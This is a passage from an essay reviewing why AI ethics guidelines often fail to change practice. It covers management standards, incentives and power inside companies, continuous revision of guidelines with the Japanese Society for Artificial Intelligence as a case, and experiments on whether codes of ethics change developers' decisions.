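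In the hiring company, senior managers would first adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. Staff would assess the risks and the likely effects on applicants, choose safeguards, and write a statement explaining which ones they had included or left out. The engineers would then run the fairness test before each release and keep the results. Internal auditors would compare the releases with the results. If they found results for only four of twelve releases, they would report this to management, which has to review the whole system at planned intervals. The company would then have to find out why the engineers skipped the test and fix the cause, perhaps by making the release software block any untested version. It would also have to check that the fix worked and record the failure and the correction.

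The management cycle required by the standard is the strongest answer to the complaint that companies treat ethics as a test to pass once and forget. But the standard doesn't set a level of fairness for hiring models. Each company sets its own objectives, so a company with a low target could run an excellent management system and still reject applicants unfairly. Outside bodies, which have their own requirements in ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), can certify that a company meets the standard. Certification is good evidence that the company is following the cycle, but much weaker evidence about the results.

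The American counterpart is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies against it. It groups the work under four headings. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's context and the people it may affect, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to treat and monitoring whether the treatment works. A company is supposed to use what it learns under one heading in its work under the others.

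The 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 is still current. Several countries issued new editions in 2026, but these adopt the same text, as the title of the German standards body's August edition indicates (DIN, 2026). Version 1.0 of the American framework is also still current, but NIST calls it a "living document" and is working on a revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If NIST does, a company that uses the framework as a reminder of possible harms would be reminded of fewer of them, even if the four headings stayed the same.

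### Measuring what is easy

All these methods produce records, but a company can produce good records about the wrong thing. Morley and colleagues give the example of a mortgage lender that explains each refusal by naming a change that would have reversed it. Suppose the lender's model is biased against women. The lender could truthfully tell a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, without mentioning that a man with her income would have got it. An auditor who checked only that every applicant received an accurate explanation would pass the lender.

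A better measure, such as approval rates for men and women with similar incomes, would catch this lender, but the next one may have a problem that nobody thought to measure. Mökander and Floridi suggest using numbers to start a discussion about a system's design rather than to certify the system as ethical. The most useful parts of AstraZeneca's audit were the arguments between the auditors and the company's experts about how to measure a model's properties. This approach makes sense inside a company that wants to learn, but it is less useful to the rejected applicant because it sets no standard that the company could fail to meet.

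A better answer to the complaint that tools are either too general or too rigid is to set the procedure and leave the content open. AstraZeneca did this by classing its systems as low, medium or high risk and requiring more oversight where the risk was greater. *Ethics as a service* proposes letting staff interpret a principle but requiring them to defend their interpretation in public. Staff could still use the procedure to justify a decision they had already made, so the proposal puts outsiders in charge of the ethics code and the audit.

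That paper also makes a criticism that is harder to answer, which is that tools set standards for AI systems but hardly anyone has tested the tools. In 2021 Morley and colleagues found little evidence that using them made AI systems easier to govern. The later review by Deng and colleagues found few controlled experiments, which suggests that this has not changed much. Researchers could test the view directly by giving a usable method to some development teams but not others, with no new penalty for either group, and comparing the systems they build.

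### Whether ethics should become rules at all

Herzog and Blank (2024) argue against turning ethics into ready-made rules. If they are right, better tools will not solve the problem, because it is a mistake to expect a tool to replace judgement.

A rule against using race in training data may reduce discrimination in a credit model. Morley and colleagues point out that the same rule could harm patients in medicine, where a model may need that information to be accurate. A developer who has learned to follow the rule may not notice the difference between the two cases. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews also suggest that people often work out what a principle means while they build, which is too late to include it in a rulebook written beforehand.

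Defenders of methods can accept much of this. Morley and her co-authors write that there is no single way to be ethical and that frameworks should work as guardrails. They draw on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people arrive at valid norms by reasoning with one another in open discussion. They see tools as a way to prompt and record that discussion. The two sides still disagree about how much a company should decide in advance.

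Some things are clearly better settled in advance. No team needs to debate afresh whether to record where its training data came from. Rules also protect people who take no part in a team's discussions. A rejected applicant can ask whether the company ran a required test, but can't check whether its engineers thought hard about fairness. Herzog and Blank's objection is persuasive when a team is choosing the measure of fairness for a new product, because the choice depends on who will use the product and what harm a mistake would do. The engineers need to discuss those questions with people who know the answers, which requires time before the release date and someone with the authority to postpone the release if the discussion goes badly.

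## The view that incentives and power inside companies decide

A company can have good methods and good reasons to use them, and still release a product it should have held back. Suppose engineers at the hiring company find, a week before launch, that their model unfairly rejects women and would take a month to repair. The delay would cost $500,000. Launching on time would carry a one-in-ten chance of a $20 million legal settlement, an expected cost of $2 million, so the company would do better to wait. But the manager who makes the decision launches anyway, because their bonus depends on launching this quarter and any settlement would come years later, out of someone else's budget.

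Researchers who blame incentives like this manager's add that ethics staff often have too little time to examine a product and no protection if they object. Their argument differs from the one about enforcement because the company in the example loses money by ignoring its own principle. A fine would give the company even more reason to wait, but it would change the launch date only if executives passed the cost on to the product manager.

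### Launch dates and metrics

Most of the evidence comes from interviews with the people who do this work. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Most were "ethics owners", whose jobs made them responsible for ethics across several parts of the company. The 25 interviews by Ali and colleagues included staff from consulting and technology firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees.

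Ethics workers told Ali and her co-authors that product teams were mostly friendly, but that product managers controlled the money and the schedule. A fairness evaluation takes staff time, and fixing any problems may require a new dataset or new labels for the old one. Executives set launch dates with investors in mind, so advice that might delay a launch met resistance. One former ethics worker said that no vice president wanted to defend a team that got in the way of someone else's launch. Teams also tended to ask for advice only after training a model, when changes cost the most. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage.

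Companies also judge their staff by numbers such as revenue, monthly users and clicks. At the meetings of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, people nearly always discussed how to add some measure of ethics to the annual reviews that affect careers. Ali and colleagues describe an intern at a company that made money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong. The company's figures would include lost clicks but not the harms its staff had prevented.

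Some ethics workers adapted by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offering to help make a better product. This can work when an unfair model is also an inaccurate one. It helps much less when the right decision is to leave AI out of a feature, and several interviewees recalled such cases. Metcalf and his co-authors worry about this kind of adaptation. They found that ethics risked being absorbed into what they call the industry's older commitments to meritocracy (roughly, the belief that talented people should decide), technological solutionism (that technology can fix most problems) and market fundamentalism (that markets are the best way to decide what to build). Ethics owners who must justify every proposal by the clicks it will bring have already accepted much of this thinking.

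### Personal ties and reorganisations

Without formal authority, ethics workers have to persuade people. One worker whom Ali and colleagues interviewed would find out who had the most influence in a team before presenting any results. Another described trying to message engineers often enough to get something done without annoying them. The interviewees worked closely with receptive teams and sometimes gave up on others. Whether a hiring model gets a fairness review may therefore depend on how well its manager gets on with the reviewer.

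Reorganisations break these ties. Technology companies often move teams because they believe it helps them respond quickly. James had three bosses during a three-month internship, and he couldn't find out which projects the company had already tried. An understanding between two people usually doesn't survive such a move, though a written procedure can. The ethics worker then has to start again with a new manager who has the same deadlines.

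Objecting can also harm a career. Dave, a man in the study who had started his company's work on AI ethics, left because he would have had to act as a whistleblower, with no protection, if a serious problem had come up around a launch. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work, ran greater risks. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

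Ordinary engineers may face a similar problem. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied what ethical concerns software engineers have and what they feel they can do about them.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

Authority inside one company may not cover a whole AI system. One firm might train a language model, a second adapt it to score résumés and a third sell the finished product to employers. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed engineers who worked on parts of such supply chains. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), their work indicates that dividing a system into modules can lead people to take responsibility only for the parts they control and to ignore harms elsewhere.

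Each engineer's position may be reasonable on its own. The firm that trained the language model does not know who will use it, and the seller cannot retrain it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that firms keep few records across the chain, so an injured person may be unable to trace the failure or find anyone able to fix it. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that even within a single company, it may be impossible to identify anyone who must answer for the result when several teams and levels of management share responsibility.

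This limits what a company can achieve by giving its ethics staff more power. Even a stronger ethics board at AstraZeneca could not have ordered the company's outside partner to share its training data. The board could at most have refused to use the partner's system.

### OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The *Financial Times* later reported that in the same month OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company had made a similar change in May 2024, when it dissolved its Superalignment team and folded the work into its wider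 research (Fortune, 2024).

Such mergers may give safety researchers more influence over a model than a separate team would have, because the researchers sit with the people building it. But a merger can also leave them reporting to a manager whose main job is to make the model more capable.

In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its preparedness framework (its published rules for handling dangerous models) and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it "sprints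 from one launch to the next". He objected to its practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and called for precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers (*OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). Some evidence supported its reply. That same week, it shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

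Robinson's account fits the view well in some respects. He had helped to write the rules and had run part of the process. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint as one about culture rather than a missing rule. But he also wrote that AI companies don't know how to work as carefully as nuclear plants do, and that AI was advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to align it with human goals. Both complaints are partly about methods. Reuters and Constantin also don't mention any launch that he tried and failed to stop.

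The shelved launch is evidence against the strongest version of the view, in which launch dates always take priority. It is harder to tell whether safety staff had real authority. If they could block the launch themselves, OpenAI had given them the authority that ethics workers elsewhere say they lack. If executives decided after seeing the results, the staff still had to persuade them, and other executives might have gone ahead.

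A few days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The three accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, and OpenAI defended the firings, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The dispute alone does not show that OpenAI punished them for raising concerns, but it may make other employees more cautious about raising theirs.

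### Limits of the interviews

People who talk to researchers about ethics at work are not a random sample. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. This could bias the results either way, since frustrated people may be keener to talk, but those with the worst stories may be barred by contract from doing so. Public resignations are an even more selective source. When safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*), colleagues who were content with their companies had no comparable reason to speak up.

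The interviewers also told participants that they wanted to learn about organisational barriers, which invites people to describe them. An ethics worker whose advice was poor might sincerely blame the schedule for a team's decision to ignore it. Product managers could give the other side, but these studies contain little from them. Ali and her co-authors did write to ten they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a team for AI ethics or responsible AI at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some ethics teams are so isolated that product managers don't know about them, let alone disagree with them.

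Some of the interviews also give some support to the other two views. When ethics workers recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them, a gap that more authority would not have filled. One social scientist said it was hard to win support because neither the law nor the research was clear. Better methods or clearer laws would address these problems. The interviews date from 2022 or earlier, though the later review by Deng and colleagues still found that organisational support lagged.

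The view also does not explain why executives withhold authority from ethics staff. In *Owning Ethics*, nearly all the interviewees cited outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. One said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. Another said that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves up to directors, senior executives and lawyers, who in some countries are liable for violations. If executives give ethics staff power mainly when they fear a scandal or a lawsuit, the view describes how the gap persists inside a company, but nobody closes it because enforcement is lacking.

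### Authority instead of more tools

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked practitioners at major companies which structures helped or hindered their work, which ones they would like, and how a company might move from its current structures to those. Such questions lead to different remedies from asking which tools developers lack. Ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study wanted reviews early in development, money and staff for tasks such as labelling data, and the authority to require changes before a launch. Dave had heard early on that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's main targets. Ali and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers and warn against relying on brave individuals in place of collective action and structural reform.

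A few companies had moved in this direction. Some interviewees described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project. If the assessment classed a product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve it. Interviewees who had such a process mostly liked it, partly because it caught problems a busy team would have missed. The committee can in principle stop a product, but its real power depends on whether it ever refuses approval and what happens to its members when it does.

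A supplier of tools would offer the hiring company's engineers a more accurate fairness test, but someone who blames incentives would keep the current test and change who decides whether to launch a model that fails it. The company could require approval from a reviewer who reports to the board and whose pay does not depend on the launch. Such a reviewer loses nothing from delay, so they may hold up products over trivial faults. The company could reduce that risk by letting the chief executive overrule the reviewer, but only with written reasons.

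A company could test this idea fairly cheaply. It could give every team the same fairness tool, require a reviewer's approval before launch for a randomly chosen subset of teams, and compare the fairness of the models that the two groups release. If the models were equally fair, reviewers' lack of authority was probably not the main problem. Reviewers would still need a guideline defining a good enough reason to stop a launch.

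## The view that guidelines must be revised continuously

A reviewer with the power to stop a launch still has to apply the guideline as it stands, and it may have been written for a different product. Suppose the hiring company replaces its scoring model with a language model that writes a short summary of each applicant for the recruiter. The company's rule requires engineers to calculate an impact ratio before each release, but the new model doesn't select anyone, so there is no ratio to calculate. Its summaries could still describe women's careers less favourably than men's, but a conscientious reviewer would have to conclude that the launch breaks no rule.

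People who fault the guidelines themselves expect gaps like this to keep appearing. They think an organisation should continually revise its guideline as the technology changes, as staff try to apply it and as other organisations publish theirs.

### How guidelines go out of date

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, people can still change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, whole industries depend on it and changing it is expensive. Gary Marchant and other legal scholars later called the lag between a technology and the rules for it the "pacing problem". People who write AI guidelines do so at the early stage, when they know least. If they plan to revise the guidelines, they can write them while the technology is still easy to change and correct them as its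 effects appear.

Fast technical change is a reason to check a guideline often, but only sometimes a reason to rewrite it. Lyria Bennett Moses's 2007 article *Recurring Dilemmas* distinguishes several problems that technical change can cause for law: a new practice may need its own rule, people may be unsure whether an old rule applies to it, or an old rule may cover too much or too little, or have lost its purpose. The hiring company's rule on impact ratios now covers too little, but its rule on keeping applicants' data secure applies to the language model as it did to its predecessor.

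Even if the technology stopped changing, people using a guideline would learn things its writers could not have known. An engineer who calculates impact ratios for a year may notice that they exclude applicants who did not finish the form. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews suggest that such learning is common in at least one field.

Authors also have blind spots, which they often share with colleagues in the same profession or country. For example, few of the guidelines that Hagendorff compared mentioned protection for whistleblowers. Reading those few would at least have made the other authors consider it, though they might still have decided against it.

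### Reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher John Rawls described a similar process of revision in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and called its goal reflective equilibrium. People begin with confident judgements about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, people may revise either. They go back and forth until the two fit, but a new case can bring them into conflict again.

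Suppose the hiring company's principle is to treat all applicants identically. It gives everyone the same timed test, and an applicant who uses a screen reader runs out of time. The engineers are sure this is unfair, so they change the principle to allow extra time. In another case, they revise their judgement instead. They see nothing wrong with marking down applicants who have gaps in their careers, until they find that most of those applicants are mothers. They keep the principle that the model should not disadvantage any group, and they stop penalising the gaps.

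A well-known weakness of this method is that people with shared prejudices can end up with principles that fit those prejudices perfectly. Norman Daniels, another American philosopher, defended a wider version in which people also test their views against rival moral positions and what they know about society. Rival positions are easy to find in other organisations' guidelines, so Daniels's version offers some philosophical support for comparative review.

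Unlike a philosopher, a company has a product to sell, and it may be tempted to count its wish to launch as one of the judgements that the principle has to fit. Rawls excluded judgements that people make when they stand to gain from the answer. If a company did the same, managers whose bonuses depend on a launch would have no say in revising the rule that might delay it.

### A review cycle

The hiring company could apply these ideas by reviewing its guidelines at least once a year. A fixed date helps because the review can start without anyone having to admit a failure. Some events should also trigger an immediate review, such as a serious complaint, a new law, a new type of system, or a report from staff that they cannot apply a rule. The switch to a language model would have triggered a review before the launch.

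The reviewers would start with incidents, including complaints and near misses. They would then ask engineers and recruiters which rules they could not follow and which achieved nothing when followed. They would consult other organisations' guidelines last, because an incident may reveal a problem that no author foresaw.

It is better to compare guidelines by starting with a question, such as what to test when a system describes applicants instead of choosing among them. Comparing headings would achieve little, since most guidelines contain a passage on fairness. Another company's guideline might require engineers to change the name on a résumé from a man's to a woman's and compare the two summaries. The reviewers would apply their own passage and the other company's to several recent cases. If both led to the same decisions, the passages would differ only in wording, and the reviewers could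 leave theirs unchanged. If the decisions differed, they would adopt, adapt or reject the other passage and record why. Recording rejections saves next year's reviewers from unknowingly repeating the same argument.

The engineers know the product best and should help with the draft, but someone who gains nothing from the launch, such as the independent board in *Ethics as a service*, should approve the draft.

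The hiring company would then publish the changes with its reasons. A good model is *情報処理学会倫理綱領改訂案* (2022), a proposal by the Information Processing Society of Japan to revise its 1996 code of ethics. It lists the current text, the proposed text and the reason in separate columns, which makes it easy to see whether a revision tightens or loosens a rule. The company would also need to state when the new rule takes effect.

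Before that date, the reviewers should write down what they expect the new rule to change. They might expect engineers to run the name test on every release, and the differences between men's and women's summaries to shrink. A year later, an auditor could check both. If the engineers ran the tests and the differences remained, the rule was the wrong way to reduce them, and the reviewers should change it again. If nobody ran the tests, the wording was probably not the problem, and the company should look at its incentives or penalties before it revises anything else.

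### The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), Japan's leading association of AI researchers, wrote an ethics guideline that it said it might revise. According to *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), the society's work on ethics began after many people criticized its journal's cover as sexist. The cover showed a humanoid maid, drawn as a young woman holding a broom and a book. Arisa Ema, a member who studied the relationship between science and society, persuaded JSAI to set up an ethics committee in 2014.

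In its slides for the annual meeting, *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* (2016), JSAI's ethics committee noted that nobody agreed on what AI was or how fast it would progress. It worried that people outside the field might issue something like "three laws of AI" without much thought during the AI boom, and it did not want ethics to become a political or marketing tool. It drafted a code for researchers partly to give people something concrete to argue about.

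JSAI published the draft on June 7, 2016, debated it at the annual meeting and posted replies to the audience's comments on June 30. The committee then took comments online and from ethicists and the society's editorial committee, and finished a new version in December. The board approved it in February 2017, by which time it was called "ethical guidelines" instead of a "code of ethics".

The English text, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, has nine articles. Eight cover members' conduct, such as respecting privacy, explaining the limits of their systems truthfully and learning from the public. The ninth requires AI itself to follow the guidelines if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The preamble states that members "shall undertake and comply with" the guidelines, while the Japanese version, JSAI's *人工知能学会 倫理指針* (2017), asks them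 only to try to act with the guidelines in mind.

The committee's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, made clear that the softer reading was closer to the intention. In the announcement, Matsuo (2017) wrote that the guidelines were "not intended to come into practice immediately". The society had no pressing plan to check whether papers or research projects complied with them. If most of the public and the members wanted a practical process, the committee intended to "further review and iterate" the text through dialogue. This promise is limited because it depends on a majority, and Matsuo did not explain how the committee would find out what the majority wanted. The guidelines leave their interpretation and review to the committee but do not set a date for a review or name an event that would start one.

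The committee consulted widely, but its guidelines also left out the incident over a magazine cover that had led to its creation. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* points out that the guidelines mention neither sexism nor gender discrimination. Article 4 warns only that AI may bring "additional inequality and discrimination". Matsuo's announcement quoted a professor's remark that the public should know that AI researchers "are not mad scientists", which the paper interprets as treating ethics as a problem of communication.

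### The meeting of May 2017

JSAI discussed the guidelines again on May 24, 2017, this time alongside two foreign texts. Slightly more than half of the audience came from outside the society. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had released the first text, the Asilomar AI Principles, that January. It listed 23 principles distilled from dozens of earlier documents. An initiative of the engineers' association IEEE had released the second, *Ethically Aligned Design*, in December 2016. It covered eight topics in 138 pages, and IEEE was collecting comments for a second version due that autumn.

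According to JSAI's report, Ema began by distinguishing research ethics, "AI ethics" and "ethical AI". Research ethics is about how researchers behave, "AI ethics" is about how people should develop AI and what it does to society, and "ethical AI" means machines that themselves act morally. JSAI's text was mostly research ethics, and the other two texts were broader. A topic missing from one text may therefore have been outside its scope rather than overlooked.

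Danit Gal, who represented the IEEE initiative, found two things in the Japanese text unusual, according to JSAI's *【Summary Report】Open Discussion* (2017). She liked its instruction to learn from society as well as communicate with it. She was less sure about Article 9, and asked whether AI should have rights as well as obligations if it might become a member of society. Matsuo answered that Japanese culture tends to see AI as a partner and that he wanted the article to prompt such questions.

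### Autonomous weapons in the three texts

The three texts differed most clearly on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. The two foreign texts discussed them by name, but JSAI's did not.

| Question | JSAI's guidelines | Asilomar Principles | *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text name autonomous weapons? | No | Yes | Yes |
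| What does it ask for? | Members must not use AI with the intention of harming others, and must try to prevent its misuse | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Meaningful human control, supported by measures such as audit trails |
| Who could act on it? | Individual researchers | Mainly governments | Engineers, their employers and professional societies |

JSAI's articles still apply to weapons in some way. Article 1 commits members to peace and safety, Article 2 forbids using AI to harm others "directly or indirectly", and Article 7 requires members to work against misuse. Suppose a defence company asks a member to build software that lets a gun fire at people attacking a military base. Read literally, Article 2 forbids the work, which would make JSAI's text stricter than the other two. But the member could argue that the gun is meant to protect soldiers and cite Article 1's mention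 of safety.

Another member might write navigation software for farm drones, which an army later uses in a weapon. Article 7 would require some effort to prevent this if it counted as misuse, but the article does not settle whether lawful military use counts. The comparison raises two questions that the committee could answer to address the missing word.

The Asilomar principle would have added little to a code for individuals, because one researcher can do little about an arms race. The demand for human control is more useful, because an engineer can design a system that waits for a person's approval. *Ethically Aligned Design* also recommended that professional codes of ethics, such as JSAI's guidelines, address systems intended to cause harm. The committee had better options than copying a passage from either foreign text. It could have added an article, published an interpretation of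 Article 2, or explained that it preferred to leave weapons to governments.

In the panel discussion, Makoto Shiono, a committee member, asked how people abroad were debating autonomous weapons and how far engineers should take part. Gal replied that such weapons already existed and that engineers should bear in mind that others might misuse their work. She then turned to JSAI's article on misuse and asked, "even if you could develop this kind of technology, should you?" One panellist thought researchers should consider good uses of the technology. Others doubted that anyone could tell what was good, and wanted ways to assess possible misuse. According to JSAI's summary, nobody proposed changing the guidelines. The meeting ended with an agreement to cooperate with IEEE and the Future of Life Institute.

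### What JSAI did after 2017

The ethics committee stayed active. According to JSAI, it got a new chair in 2018, and in 2019 it held a session called "Is there freedom in AI research?" and created a prize for work on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI. In 2021, also according to JSAI, it published a report on a symposium about diversity and inclusion among AI researchers. That topic was closer to the subject of the 2014 scandal than anything in the guidelines. In 2022 it held a session on AI, creativity and copyright.

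The society also responded to the new generation of AI systems, in two documents separate from the guidelines. On April 25, 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, JSAI published a message on large generative models, and on June 13, 2026, it published recommendations to mark its 40th anniversary. Neither document's title mentions the guidelines.

JSAI probably never amended the guidelines themselves. The committee's notices from August 2018 to December 2019 and from January 2021 to June 2026 mention no amendment. The society could have made one outside those periods, but *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, published in November 2023, still cites the 2017 text. JSAI did not strictly break its word, since Matsuo had promised further review only if a majority wanted a practical process. But the record shows that a stated intention to revise achieves little without a date or a trigger.

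Leaving the text alone may also have been reasonable. Article 6 already obliges members to be truthful about a system's limits, and its current wording covers a language model that invents facts. Similarly, the AI researcher Hiroshi Maruyama described the JSAI and IEEE guidelines as universal in *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What we should do as AI researchers"), and added three urgent tasks for researchers: describing the technology accurately, thinking harder about its real threats, and facing the uncomfortable questions that AI research raises. On this approach, an organisation keeps its principles stable and issues shorter texts as new problems come up.

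That division of labour makes sense for broad principles like JSAI's, but it would not have helped the hiring company, whose rule named a specific test. It also works only if members know that the later texts exist and how they relate to the guidelines. Article 2, for example, tells members to respect intellectual property, but a member building an image generator may want to know whether they should use living artists' work even where the law allows it. If a later message answers that question, the article should at least refer to it.

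### Comparison without a change in conduct

Comparative review can make guidelines more alike without changing anyone's behaviour. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations facing uncertainty tend to imitate others that seem successful or legitimate. Japan's government guidelines fit that description quite well. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* reports that, according to a member of the group that wrote a ministry's AI principles, the group had combined existing principles, including those of IEEE and the Future of Life Institute. A later government council closely compared its wording with the European Commission's guidelines.

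The Asilomar Principles themselves drew on earlier texts, so some ideas may have been copied more than once. A committee that finds the same principle in ten guidelines may take this as a sign of wide agreement, even if nine of them copied it from the tenth.

Merging texts can also hide disagreements. Another interviewee recalled that computer scientists in the ministry's group thought humans would be unable to control future AI, while legal scholars insisted that humans must be able to. The group chose abstract, non-binding language that both sides could accept. Its 2017 guidelines for AI research and development also included regular review among their basic philosophies, so the ministry had adopted much of what supporters of revision recommend. The article nonetheless concludes that Japan's approach lacked mechanisms for putting the principles into practice and amounted to ethics washing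 on a national scale. It draws on policy documents and three interviews, so it is better evidence of how committees wrote the principles than of what developers did with them.

Supporters of comparative review can reply that these committees were looking for common ground when they should have been looking for differences. Under JSAI's Article 7, for instance, people who discover and report misuse shall suffer no loss. Other organisations could have learned from this, but a committee looking for common ground would drop it because it is rare. It would also drop Article 9, as the government's texts did. Dropping Article 9 may have been right, but reviewers who compare texts properly would have to give a reason for it.

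This answers the complaint about sameness well, but only partly answers the one about conduct. A better passage on whistleblowers protects them only once an employer follows it. An auditor checking what changed, in the last step of the review cycle, would find the failure, but the organisation would still need a reason to act on the auditor's report.

### Whether a changeable text can bind

A guideline that is always open to change may also fail to constrain anyone. Suppose the hiring company promises never to release a model with an impact ratio below 0.8. A new model scores 0.77 a week before launch, and managers lower the threshold to 0.75, claiming that experience justifies the change. Even when managers act in good faith, engineers may put off complying with a rule they expect the next version to drop.

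The Japanese texts suggest that this worry is realistic. The ministry's guidelines cited AI's continuing development as a reason not to treat them as a step towards regulation. When a member of the public asked about restrictions on research at the May 2017 meeting, the panellists replied that JSAI's guidelines would impose none. In both cases, an unfinished text was presented as not yet binding.

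But a rule can change and still be binding. Many American cities update their building codes every few years, and a builder still has to follow the version that applies to their permit. When Shiono asked Gal whether *Ethically Aligned Design* bound researchers, she said "in short no, but in a longer answer, yes", because IEEE also writes technical standards that turn such recommendations into specific requirements. An organisation can keep discussing its principles while its engineers work to a fixed standard.

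The comparison with law works less well for a company that revises its own rules, because the hiring company's managers can rewrite their threshold, while a builder cannot rewrite the building code. Companies can limit this power by making their rules harder to loosen than to tighten. The hiring company could let managers raise the threshold at once, but require an outside board's approval and six months' public notice to lower it. The model that scored 0.77 would still fail, and the engineers would have to repair it or wait.

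## Do guidelines change what developers do?

The four views disagree on five questions that evidence could settle: whether guidelines change what individual developers do, whether companies keep the pledges they sign, whether public bodies and professional societies revise their guidelines, whether companies tighten or loosen their own rules, and whether laws and outside assessors narrow the gap. Developers come first here because they make the daily choices about data and design that guidelines try to influence.

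### Reading a code of ethics

In 2018 the ACM, the computing association, updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. The ACM calls the code a basis for ethical decision making. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this claim in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), recruiting 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

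Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in the same 11 situations. Most came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars look cleaner during emissions tests.

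Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

This result is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers were likely to detect an effect on a given question only if it was around 27 percentage points or more. If the code had changed the answers of one professional in ten, they would probably have missed it. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what a code adds to a general reminder. Participants also only said what they would do, and they had to choose between two options when a real developer might reject both.

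Participants also read the code only once. Nobody trained them in it, discussed it with them or penalised them for ignoring it, and a company that took its code seriously would do all three. The result fits the view that principles fail because enforcement is weak, but it also fits the view that they fail for lack of methods, since a short code doesn't explain how to apply it. The experiment has less bearing on incentives, because nobody's bonus depended on the answers. McNamara and colleagues note that several similar experiments in other occupations found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

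Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal in response to a question at the end. None of them had agreed to write the test-evading software, whereas some of the other students had. The researchers suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from a code. But knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers could not check whether the pattern held for professionals.

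### Later experiments

Researchers have since tried other ways of influencing AI developers. *Elevating Developers' Accountability Awareness in AI Systems Development* (Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised online experiment that tested different arguments for why developers are accountable. Some arguments were about accountability for how developers build a system (process), and others were about accountability for what the system does (outcomes). The process arguments made developers feel more accountable, but the two kinds worked about equally well when backed with evidence.

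This is useful to guideline writers because a developer has more control over how they test a hiring model than over what recruiters later do with it. However, Schmidt and colleagues measured how accountable developers felt, and a developer who feels accountable may still run out of time. Their follow-up interviews also indicated that the organisation affects how accountable developers feel.

In an earlier study, *How AI Developers’ Perceived Accountability Shapes Their AI Design Decisions*, Bartsch and Schmidt (2023) surveyed 132 people about design choices in an imagined scenario. Developers who felt accountable tended to choose systems that were less autonomous and easier to understand, but also systems that could learn more after release. The last choice may not be the responsible one. For example, a hiring model that keeps learning from recruiters' decisions may soon behave differently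 from the version that the engineers tested. The survey can't show that feeling accountable caused any of these choices.

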